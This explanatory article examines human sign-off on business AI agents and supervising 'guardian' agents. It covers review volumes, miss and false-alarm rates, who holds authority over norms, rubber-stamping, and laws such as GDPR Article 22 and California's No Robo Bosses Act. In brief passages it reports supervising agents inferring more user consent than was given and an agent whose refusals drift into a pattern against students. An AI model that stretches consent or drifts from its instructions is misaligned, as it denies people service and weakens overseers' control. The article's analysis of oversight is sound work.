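# Human sign-off on AI agents in business, and the limits of supervising agents with other agents

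## What sign-off and supervising agents are

Human sign-off on an AI agent means that a named person must decide that an action, plan or rule is acceptable before it takes effect. A supervising agent is a second AI system that reviews what the first one does and may allow an action, block it or pass it to a person. Vendors now offer supervising agents as a partial replacement for human approvers because agents in business take more actions than people can read. A business can test how accurate supervising agents are, but how far they can replace people also depends on who has the right to decide what is acceptable, which testing can't settle.

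### Working agents and the volume of their actions

A chatbot produces text for a person to read. An agent can also use tools to act, for example by changing a database record, sending an email or moving money. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own steps and tool use in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an employee submits photographs of receipts from a business trip, and the agent transcribes them, extracts the amounts, assigns categories and files an expense claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again. This step was not scripted,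 so no one could have approved it beforehand.

A *working agent* is an AI system that carries out a business task by taking actions in real systems. The *deploying organisation* is the business that uses the agent and gives it access and authority.

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that looks up orders, changes delivery addresses, issues refunds and writes to customers. It takes 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are unacceptable, such as a refund to the wrong account. If people reviewed every action before it was taken, at half a minute each, the reviews would take about 83 hours a day. The retailer would need ten or eleven people reviewing for full eight-hour shifts, and each would see about one unacceptable action per shift. Customers would meanwhile wait for refunds that the agent had already prepared. The reviewers' attention would probably slip too. Anthropic's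 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people no longer look closely at what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from the company's business customers. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who may bring the harder tasks, tend to give agents more freedom. The figures are limited because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in customers' own systems. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls and customer service no more than a few per cent, so the best available data on agents at work cover programming far better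 than retail.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI agents vary widely. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, from the research and advisory firm Gartner, reports that 17% of organisations in its 2026 survey of technology executives had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. An article in The Hacker News (2026), contributed by the security vendor Orchid Security, cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 70% of enterprises had agents in production. The article defines an agent as "any system that can answer and act", which would include many more systems. Gartner also forecasts that the average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, in a release reprinted by Business News This Week as *Gartner Identifies Six Steps to Manage AI Agent Sprawl*. A ten-thousandfold rise in three years is somewhat doubtful, but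 even a hundredth of the forecast number would give the average company 1,500 agents to keep track of.

### Sign-off on an action, a plan or a rule

Sign-off on an *action* is the familiar kind. For example, the retailer's agent proposes a £60 refund, a team leader clicks "approve", and the customer gets the money.

Sign-off on a *plan* comes earlier and covers more. After a courier strike, the agent might propose to write to 400 customers, offer each a voucher or a refund, and close their complaints. The team leader reads the proposal, changes what she dislikes and approves it once. Anthropic added a feature like this, called Plan Mode, to its coding agent Claude Code because people tuned out repeated requests about single steps. The company reports that users tend to want to exercise judgement most on overall strategy. But a plan cannot cover what the agent meets on the way, such as the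 hotel bill over the cap.

Sign-off on a *rule* covers actions that no agent has proposed yet. For example, a company might adopt the rule that refunds under £50 to the card that paid for the order need no approval. That one decision may govern thousands of refunds a week, and a mistake in the rule would be repeated just as often.

People seem to treat the three levels very differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it concedes that most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands. A plan also contains more to disagree with, so the gap between the two figures does not reflect attention alone. The data on rules are harder to explain away. By June 2026,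 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added a rule to their settings file that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command at all and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, which means they had approved in advance almost anything the agent might later do.

### Who reviews, and when

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each step. Gartner (2026), in a May release on governing agents, ranks agents at four levels of autonomy: some only read data, some draft work for people to carry out, some act after "explicit human approval for every action", and some act on their own within set limits. Sagar Shah, an associate partner at the consultancy McKinsey, used the term "human in command" for approval at each important step, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq about a London conference in September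 2026. Under this arrangement, the agent can prepare work such as a contract negotiation but takes no binding action without sign-off.

In a looser arrangement, a person watches the agent and steps in when needed. Shah distinguished a human "in the loop", who shares the decision with the agent and can redirect it while it works, from a human "on the loop", who lets the agent run a repeatable task and intervenes when something looks wrong. People use these phrases in very different ways. For example, Anthropic reports that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop "in some way", by which it means any kind of human involvement.

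As Claude Code users gain experience, they shift from approving actions towards watching the agent. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. The share of turns in which they interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this rise as active monitoring, which surely explains some of it. But when the company had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of interruptions, it attributed 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, which has little to do with supervision.

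A person can also review an agent's actions afterwards. At Gartner's highest level of autonomy, people look at exceptions, logs and overall results rather than individual decisions. This works if the organisation can undo the damage. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, but its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the retailer's agent does all day.

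Finally, a supervising agent may decide whether an action goes ahead. It compares the working agent's proposed action with the retailer's policy, then allows it, stops it, or passes it to a person, which is known as *escalation*. Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both use an AI reviewer for approvals that a person used to give. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, found that only a small share of agent actions needed its reviewing model, because sandboxes (closed-off areas in which the agent can do little harm) and lists of permitted commands already covered many of the others. The retailer could similarly let order look-ups through, have the payment system refuse any refund above £500, and send the remaining actions to the supervising agent.

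Most organisations will mix these arrangements. Shah expected that in most live uses, a person would still sign off on consequential actions or take part in the decision for the next six to twelve months. Shah also expected more repeatable work to move to supervision within two to three years.

### Three jobs inside the word "oversight"

Each of these arrangements goes by the name of oversight, and the word hides three jobs.

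One is *setting a norm*. A norm is a standard, written or not, for what a working agent may do in a given organisation. Suppose a retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer of ten years returns a coat on day 33. Until someone at the retailer decides how much leeway loyal customers get, there is no right answer about whether the agent may refund her, so even a very capable reviewer can't find one.

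Another is *judging whether a case falls under the norm*. The retailer has decided that damaged goods qualify for a refund at any time, and a customer sends a photograph of a crushed box with an intact kettle inside. The norm and the facts are clear enough, but whether a crushed box makes the kettle "damaged goods" is still an open question.

The third job is *detecting a breach*. For example, an agent might pay a refund that was due, in the right amount, but to a stranger's account. Anyone who saw this would call it unacceptable, but it is hard to spot among 10,000 actions that mostly look alike.

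The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More reviewers, or faster ones, will help find the misdirected refund but won't settle the coat case, which needs a decision from someone entitled to make it. The kettle case needs better wording or a few worked examples. The three jobs are easy to confuse because a person who approves refunds one at a time does them all with the same click. The team leader who lets the day-33 refund through, for example, may have set a norm for loyal customers without noticing.

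Products that supervise agents tend to be designed to apply norms set elsewhere. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* separates "guardrails", which define appropriate behaviour and its limits, from the agents that will enforce those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lets a business write part of the policy that the reviewer applies. In the consultancy Deloitte's discussion of software for loan operations, designers choose which outputs the supervising agent covers, which criteria it applies and how it responds to a failure before it judges anything. In practice, however, a supervising agent still has to allow or block an action when the policy is vague, and a few thousand such decisions can amount to a norm that nobody at the business chose.

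### Guardian agents

The best-known commercial name for a supervising agent is *guardian agent*, a term that Gartner coined, according to the trade publication IT Brew (2026). Gartner was using the term by October 2024, when it predicted that 40% of chief information officers would demand guardian agents by 2028 to "autonomously track, oversee, or contain the results of AI agent actions" (Gartner, 2024).

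Gartner (2025) gave a fuller account in June of the following year. It described guardian agents as AI-based technologies that range from assistants, which help people to review and monitor, to autonomous agents that redirect or block other agents' actions to keep them in line with predefined goals. It named three uses. *Reviewers* check what an AI system has written for accuracy and acceptable use, *monitors* track actions so that a person or another AI system can follow up, and *protectors* adjust or block actions and permissions during the work. The category is therefore wider than the AI approver that stands in for a person, since a monitor may leave every decision to people and only a protector can stop a refund.

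Gartner published its first Market Guide for guardian agents in February 2026. According to the guide, as quoted by The Hacker News, these agents "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries". The guide requires three capabilities: tracing what each agent does, checking continuously that agents remain secure and compliant, and enforcing policy by inspecting actions as they happen. It also calls for guardian agents that the business owns and that work across all its suppliers, on the grounds that no single platform can follow an agent that moves between several.

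The main benefit promised for the category is less work for people. Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst most associated with the term, argued in the 2025 release that "humans cannot keep up" with the errors and malicious activity of fast-moving systems of agents, and Gartner's explainer describes reducing the number of things a person has to review. In an April release on business software, Gartner (2026) expects workflows with many approvals to change first, as authority passes to "policy-bound agents" and the people involved become stewards who supervise outcomes.

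These forecasts come from Gartner, which sells advice on the market it describes. According to Gartner figures reported by IT Brew, businesses now spend less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents, a share Gartner expects to reach 5–7% by 2028. The Market Guide describes current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots". It also warns that guardian agents can introduce errors and vulnerabilities and therefore need independent controls.

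### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Any reviewer, human or machine, can fail in two ways. The *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that the reviewer lets through. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer blocks. Suppose the retailer installs a supervising agent with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. An average day then looks like this:

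| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The two rates have very different denominators, so a small false-alarm rate can still make most blocks wrong. At a rate of 1%, the supervising agent wrongly blocks about 100 actions a day, and only 8 of its roughly 108 blocks, about 7%, stop anything unacceptable. A person who reviews every block will therefore find the agent mistaken more than nine times in ten. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a reviewer that approved everything would be right about 99.9% of the retailer's actions while missing every unacceptable one.

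Both rates also depend on somebody's prior decision about which actions are acceptable. If the two actions that the supervising agent missed were refunds to loyal customers a few days after the deadline, and the retailer then decided to allow such refunds, the day would contain only 8 unacceptable actions, all of them blocked. The miss rate would fall from 20% to zero without any change in the supervising agent.

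## Settle who has the final say on acceptable behaviour

Somebody had to be entitled to allow the retailer's late refunds to loyal customers. The usual answer is that the deploying organisation has that right and the supervising agent does not, however accurate the agent becomes. The argument has four premises:

1. The organisation answers for what its agents do.
2. What counts as acceptable depends on the organisation's own aims and trade-offs.
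3. No written rule covers every case, so someone must decide where the rules run out.
4. A supervising agent applies a standard whose authority comes from someone else.

The conclusion is that the organisation holds *final authority*, the right to settle what is acceptable when people, rules and agents disagree. Most of the argument supports only this authority over norms, not a requirement that a person approve every important action, which would be a much larger job.

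### The organisation answers for the consequences

When the retailer's agent pays a refund to a stranger, the customer complains to the retailer, which loses the money and perhaps the customer. A court would probably hold the retailer responsible too, as a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a chatbot's wrong advice in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. If the supervising agent had the final say on refunds, it would be setting risks that only others bear.

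*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a moral version of this premise. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who deploys an agent must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. She must explain and justify her conduct, but she may turn out to deserve no blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. Baum and colleagues reply that the person who deployed the agent had an earlier opportunity, when she chose what precautions to take.

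If the reply works, responsibility arises when the organisation sets its norms and decides how to check on them. That supports human authority over norms, but gives no reason for a person to judge individual refunds. Employers are already responsible for a great deal of work that no manager has inspected.

The organisation has a strong claim to the final say, but not an exclusive one. Baum and colleagues hold an agent's provider answerable when the technology fails to follow reasonable instructions, and they think the provider and user can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Customers also live with the consequences. The account covers individuals who supervise agents and leaves institutions to future work, so a retailer that relies on it has to name the people who will be answerable.

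### Acceptability depends on the organisation's aims

A discount chain that competes on price may refuse the coat on day 33, while a department store that competes on service accepts it, and both may be right. A supervising agent could estimate what each policy would cost, but it could not work out from that estimate which kind of shop the owners want to run.

This holds only within limits that the organisation does not set. No business aim makes it acceptable to deceive customers or to refuse them refunds because of their race. Even within those limits, an organisation rarely has a single set of aims. A retailer's finance department may want fewer goodwill refunds while customer service wants more, and appealing to the retailer's aims can't resolve that disagreement until someone has the right to choose between the two.

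A business can record most of these choices in advance as norms. A person needs to look at an individual case only when it involves a trade-off that nobody has considered, such as whether to accept another late return from a loyal customer who often returns things late.

### No written rule covers every case

In economics, a *complete contingent contract* fixes the reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the reward functions used to score outcomes for an AI system. Both fall short in practice for similar reasons.

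Contracts have gaps partly because people can't foresee everything. In one of the paper's examples, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Drafting also takes time, and extra terms can create more disputes. Some facts are too hard to verify, such as whether a customer found a kettle broken when she opened the box. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, or because they trust a court to fill it with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

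Businesses now instruct their agents largely in ordinary language, but the problem remains because a new fact can change what the known facts are reasons to do. Baum and colleagues describe a researcher whose agent may decline unsolicited media requests, a permission that lapses if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. They doubt that any fuller wording of the original rule could have prevented this surprise.

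Someone therefore has to decide the cases that the rules don't cover, but it need not be the organisation. In the economic theory, control should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result, which sometimes means selling the firm to the person who runs it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the organisation's wider goals. They ask whether a system that tags photographs on a social network should also earn rewards for the network's growth and lose them for bad publicity. A refund agent that weighed margins, loyalty and reputation could decide many of these cases itself. The retailer would still have to decide how much each one counts, so the agent's decisions would depend on the retailer's aims.

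Society also fills some gaps before any manager has considered them, which makes the organisation's task harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase because its reward takes no account of vases. A human porter whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks round it, since she knows that custom and the courts would treat breaking it as a wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict such judgements. Present-day agents, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, probably avoid most mistakes of this kind already. But the paper also describes cases with no easy answer, such as when the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, or when the vase is sacred to those same patients.

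Of the four premises, this one comes closest to requiring a person to judge single cases, because a gap in the rules only shows up when a case arises that they don't cover. When the coat arrives on day 33, somebody has to decide what to do about it. That decision can serve as the rule for later coats, so a person has to decide again only when a case differs in some way that matters.

### A supervising agent applies someone else's standard

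A supervising agent can block a refund because the retailer adopted the refund policy and gave the agent the power to enforce it. The agent's accuracy is a reason to trust it with that power, but accuracy alone doesn't give it the right to block refunds.

Someone with delegated authority can still have the final say in a single case. A football referee did not write the laws of the game, yet her decision on a penalty stands. The retailer could let the supervising agent's decisions on refunds stand in the same way, and could even let the agent choose how much leeway loyal customers get. In both cases the retailer would keep the power to change or end the arrangement. The premise therefore supports the retailer's right to do so, but does not settle who judges each refund. It also means that the agent has only the authority it was granted. This matters because, in tests, supervising agents have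 read more consent into a user's words than the user gave.

### The case for leaving more to agents

Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that people cannot supervise AI systems one decision at a time. His company, Holistic AI, sells software for governing AI. He thinks human reviewers do not stop failures that happen at machine speed and can at best explain them afterwards. His examples include flash crashes in financial markets and runaway spending on advertisements, though he offers no measurements. His figure of millions of decisions a second suits trading better than refunds. But the retailer could hardly pay for 83 hours of review a day, so he is right that people cannot review every action, even at its modest scale.

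Kazim still gives people the job of defining the rules and thresholds, designing the escalation paths and owning the outcomes. His argument refutes the case for sign-off on every action, but the organisation keeps the final say on acceptable behaviour. However, agents may meet new situations faster than managers can decide what is acceptable in them. The retailer can prepare by setting a default, such as holding any refund outside the written rules until a person decides on it.

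Agents may also apply a norm more consistently than people do. The retailer's ten or eleven reviewers would surely disagree about the crushed box with the intact kettle. A single supervising agent with one set of instructions might treat such boxes more alike, but the retailer would have to test this, because small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer. If the agent did prove more consistent, that would be a good reason to let it judge which cases fall under the norm, but not to let it choose the norm, because a consistent reviewer repeats a bad norm in every case.

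An agent can also draft norms. It could read 10,000 past refunds, notice that team leaders usually accept requests from loyal customers up to five days late, and propose that as a rule. This may be useful, since managers often can't describe the norm they have been following. It is also the most serious challenge to the argument. If a manager adopts a draft she hasn't understood, the agent has in effect made the decision, even though she still has the right to make it.

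### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss loses real authority because she lacks information, but keeps her formal authority.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate have several possible projects, and at most one goes ahead. The projects look alike at first, and some would do real damage. The boss's favourite is worth $B$ to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth $b$ to him. Their interests overlap, so his favourite brings her $\alpha B$ on average and hers brings him $\beta b$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are above 0 and no higher than 1. The boss learns the facts about all the projects with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. Learning costs them effort, $g_P(E)$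 and $g_A(e)$, and each further step towards certainty costs more. When the boss has formal authority, their payoffs are:

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$$

With probability $E$, the boss knows the facts and picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither knows them, nothing goes ahead and both get zero.

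Suppose a team leader at the retailer has formal authority over 1,000 complaints, and a working agent proposes remedies. She has time to investigate 5% of the complaints, so $E$ is 0.05. The agent finds a remedy for 80% of them, so $e$ is 0.8. In 90% of those cases it is the remedy she would have chosen, and in the rest it is worthless to her but harmless, so $\alpha$ is 0.9.

| Outcome | Complaints |
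|---|---|
| The team leader investigates and chooses the remedy | 50 |
| The agent's proposal passes, and she would have chosen the same | 684 |
| The agent's proposal passes, and she would have chosen differently | 76 |
| Neither finds a remedy, and nothing happens | 190 |

Her right to decide makes very little difference here. If the retailer let the agent decide, and she could only suggest remedies where it had none, her payoff would fall by $Ee(1-\alpha)B$, provided both put in the same effort as before. The right matters only when both have the facts and disagree. With these numbers, that happens in 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.4% of cases, so she overrules the agent in four of the 1,000 complaints.

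She has good reason to approve the rest. When she has not investigated, the agent's proposal is worth $0.9B$ to her on average, a refusal is worth nothing, and a remedy picked blindly could do damage. She knows that 76 of her approvals will be wrong, but not which ones. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model an uninformed boss can do no better.

A better agent makes the habit even more reasonable. The team leader should investigate until the effort of looking into one more case outweighs the benefit, which is $(1-\alpha e)B$. If a good remedy is worth £5 to the retailer, one more investigation is worth £1.40 at the starting values of $\alpha$ and $e$. If both rise to 0.99, it is worth about 10p, or half a minute of her time at £12 an hour. Urgency also reduces investigation. Aghion and Tirole find that when delay is harmful, the boss investigates only briefly, and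 not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough.

The result depends on bad proposals being harmless. Suppose instead that each one costs the retailer $L$. Blind approval beats refusal only while $L$ is less than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times $B$, which is nine times $B$ in this example. For the retailer's whole stream of actions, of which 99.9% are acceptable, the limit is 999 times the value of an ordinary good action. A misdirected £60 refund falls within that limit if an ordinary good action is worth more than about 6p, but deleting the customer database surely does not. A reviewer who has not examined an action like that should refuse it. She might also first demand proof that it is harmless. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed boss can sometimes use her formal authority to make a subordinate rule out a harmful project, as long as she can easily verify what he shows her.

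Parts of the model transfer poorly to AI. Aghion and Tirole find that a company can gain from keeping its managers overloaded, because a human subordinate puts in less effort when the boss is likely to overrule him. An AI agent has no obvious private benefit that would make it respond this way. Baum and colleagues reject the assumption that AI agents have rival interests, and worry instead about agents whose behaviour drifts away from their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to AI, but only as speculation about future systems that act strategically. The argument about rubber-stamping doesn't require agents to act strategically, because it rests on the gap in information.

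The team leader may do more good by clarifying the refund policy than by investigating more complaints. In the model, doubling her investigations to 10% would make another 14 complaints in 1,000 end as she wished, while spending that time on a clearer policy that raised $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.95 would make another 38 do so. Aghion and Tirole treat $\alpha$ as fixed, but they mention rules that restrict a subordinate's choices as one way to raise it.

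Distinguishing formal from real authority helps with norms that an agent has drafted. A refund policy might contain 40 rules, and the team leader could check every one, so she would have most of the real authority over the policy as well as the formal authority. If the agent drafted 400 rules overnight and she had to approve them by morning, she would be rubber-stamping them.

### The moral crumple zone

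The team leader's name is on all 76 wrong remedies she approved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what may follow when such a mistake becomes a scandal. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and primary control passed from the automation to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it. They misread the situation and pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news outlets focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew of the fault and had begun replacing the sensors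 on other aircraft. United States regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on an aircraft's operation, and Elish argues that control has spread to software and its designers while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had a similar aftermath. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so operators had to infer it from a misleading tank reading. They shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse, and the press still blamed human error.

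The operators in both cases did make serious mistakes, as Elish accepts. She deals with public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often the pattern occurs. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced them to software. Moral crumple zones seem more likely when an accident makes news immediately and an operator is nearby.

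*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, mentions that Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Such a rule may be well intentioned, and an experienced engineer may catch errors that a junior one misses. But she may also be blamed for code she had no time to read, and human approvers have a poor record even under better conditions. The column warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it.

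The retailer's managers decide how many complaints the team leader handles, what she can look up and how long customers wait. If they make her the final authority but give her enough time to review only 5% of the complaints, they should answer for most of what she approves.

### Oversight by anticipation

People who can't judge most of an agent's actions as they happen can still decide beforehand how it should act. Baum and colleagues call this *anticipatory oversight*. A person writes a *normative agenda*, which covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions for escalation. She later reads records of what the agent did and revises the agenda. She still steps in while the agent is working, but on conditions she has already set.

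In their main example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, which runs to dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, it mostly refuses students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, though she might have approved each refusal separately. She has to look at the whole week to discover a norm that she held but had never written down. The example counts against the idea that sign-off on each action is the most thorough form of control.

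The proposal is philosophical, and no trial yet shows how well managers write such agendas. Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records can turn into a ritual that creates an illusion of control. They also require the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes, which is a demanding condition. They think that current agents often fail to meet their requirements, and that organisations should hold back high-risk agents until those agents meet them. The retailer could easily check this condition for its own agent by shortening the return period from 30 days to 20 in a test system and seeing whether the agent refuses a return made on day 25.

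### Who decides in each of the three jobs

The argument succeeds for *setting a norm*. The retailer has to decide how much leeway loyal customers get, within the limits of law and custom, and an agent's draft has no force until someone with the right to make that decision adopts it. That person also needs a remit beyond customer service, because refund policy affects finance just as much. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies usually keep decisions central when one division's choice affects the others.

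For *judging whether a case falls under the norm*, the argument gives people a right to overrule the supervising agent but no duty to judge every case. The retailer may let the agent decide whether a crushed box makes the kettle "damaged goods" if tests show that the agent judges such cases well enough. A person has to decide when the rules conflict or don't cover the case, because the decision will act as a new norm. A person should also check cases where a mistake would be too serious to justify approving the agent's decision unseen.

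The team leader's authority to decide what is acceptable does not make her any better at *detecting a breach*, such as a misdirected refund. The retailer should give this job to whichever reviewer, or combination of reviewers, misses the fewest breaches without raising too many false alarms.

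## Check which decisions the law reserves for a person

If the law requires a person to make a decision, the retailer can't leave it to a supervising agent, even one that misses fewer breaches than its staff do. The main laws rarely require this for everyday work such as refunds. They focus on decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, such as refusing them credit or firing them. For each law or guideline, the retailer needs to know whether a supervising agent alone would satisfy it, and whether a person who approves decisions without reading them would.

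### Automated decisions about people in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU Court of Justice treats the article as a general prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody invokes the right.

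Suppose the retailer also sells in the EU and lets customers pay for furniture in instalments. If its working agent refuses credit to a customer, Article 22 very likely applies. Refusing a £60 refund is probably too minor for the article to apply, although a customer who was legally owed the money could argue that the refusal had legal effects.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision, when a customer objects.

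A credit refusal still falls under Article 22 when one agent supervises another, because two AI systems are still automated processing. To rely on the two agents alone, the retailer would need to meet one of the exceptions and have staff who can reconsider a refusal.

It is harder to say whether a person's approval makes a difference. The Court came close to addressing this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions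 about contracts.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to Germany for a decision on whether German law provided a valid exception.

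In effect, the Court looked at real rather than formal authority. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a commentary in Law360, concludes that the bank staff's involvement made no difference because they followed the score in almost every case. The team leader who overruled her agent in four of 1,000 complaints would be in a similar position if she were reviewing credit applications. A court might well find that the agent was making the decisions, so a person who approves without reading probably does not satisfy Article 22.

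The Court did not say how much human review would be enough for a business that uses its own agent. Its ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the gap in protection arose because three parties were involved. A high rate of agreement between reviewer and agent is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who studied every application might agree with a very accurate agent as often as one who studied none. A retailer that relies on human review should therefore keep evidence of what the reviewer examined.

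The ruling may also affect vendors. If a vendor's agent gave each shopper a fraud score, and the retailer refused credit to nearly everyone with a high score, the vendor might itself be making automated decisions about those shoppers.

### Discipline and dismissal in California

California has a more detailed rule for employers, the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, called it the country's first such law in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

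The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition of such a system covers most AI systems that score, classify or recommend, if their output helps or replaces human judgement and materially affects people.

If the employer relies "primarily" on such a system, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples, supervisor evaluations or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

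The retailer might have a warehouse in California where an agent tracks packing speeds and recommends dismissing the slowest worker. If the manager checks the shift records and finds that the worker's scanner was broken for two weeks, the retailer has to disregard the recommendation. If the records support the recommendation, the retailer can dismiss him, but it has to tell him in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. He can also ask for a description of the data about him that the system used.

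A supervising agent alone fails this test because the law requires a person to corroborate the recommendation. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading also fails, because she hasn't compared the recommendation with anything. This law prohibits rubber-stamping more clearly than the others discussed here, because it requires a person to check evidence, not merely be present.

Employers may still find ways round the law because it does not define "primarily" or specify how thorough the corroboration must be. An employer might claim, for example, that the agent's score was only one factor among many. As a partial safeguard, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although the state can also sue for punitive damages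 and legal costs.

The law also leaves out hiring and promotion. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered both. According to HR Dive, he objected that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even the most innocuous tools.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is also binding law, but its human oversight rules do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that issues refunds probably would not.

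The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

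*Article 14*, in the European Commission's amended text, sets requirements for the design of these systems. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
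- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

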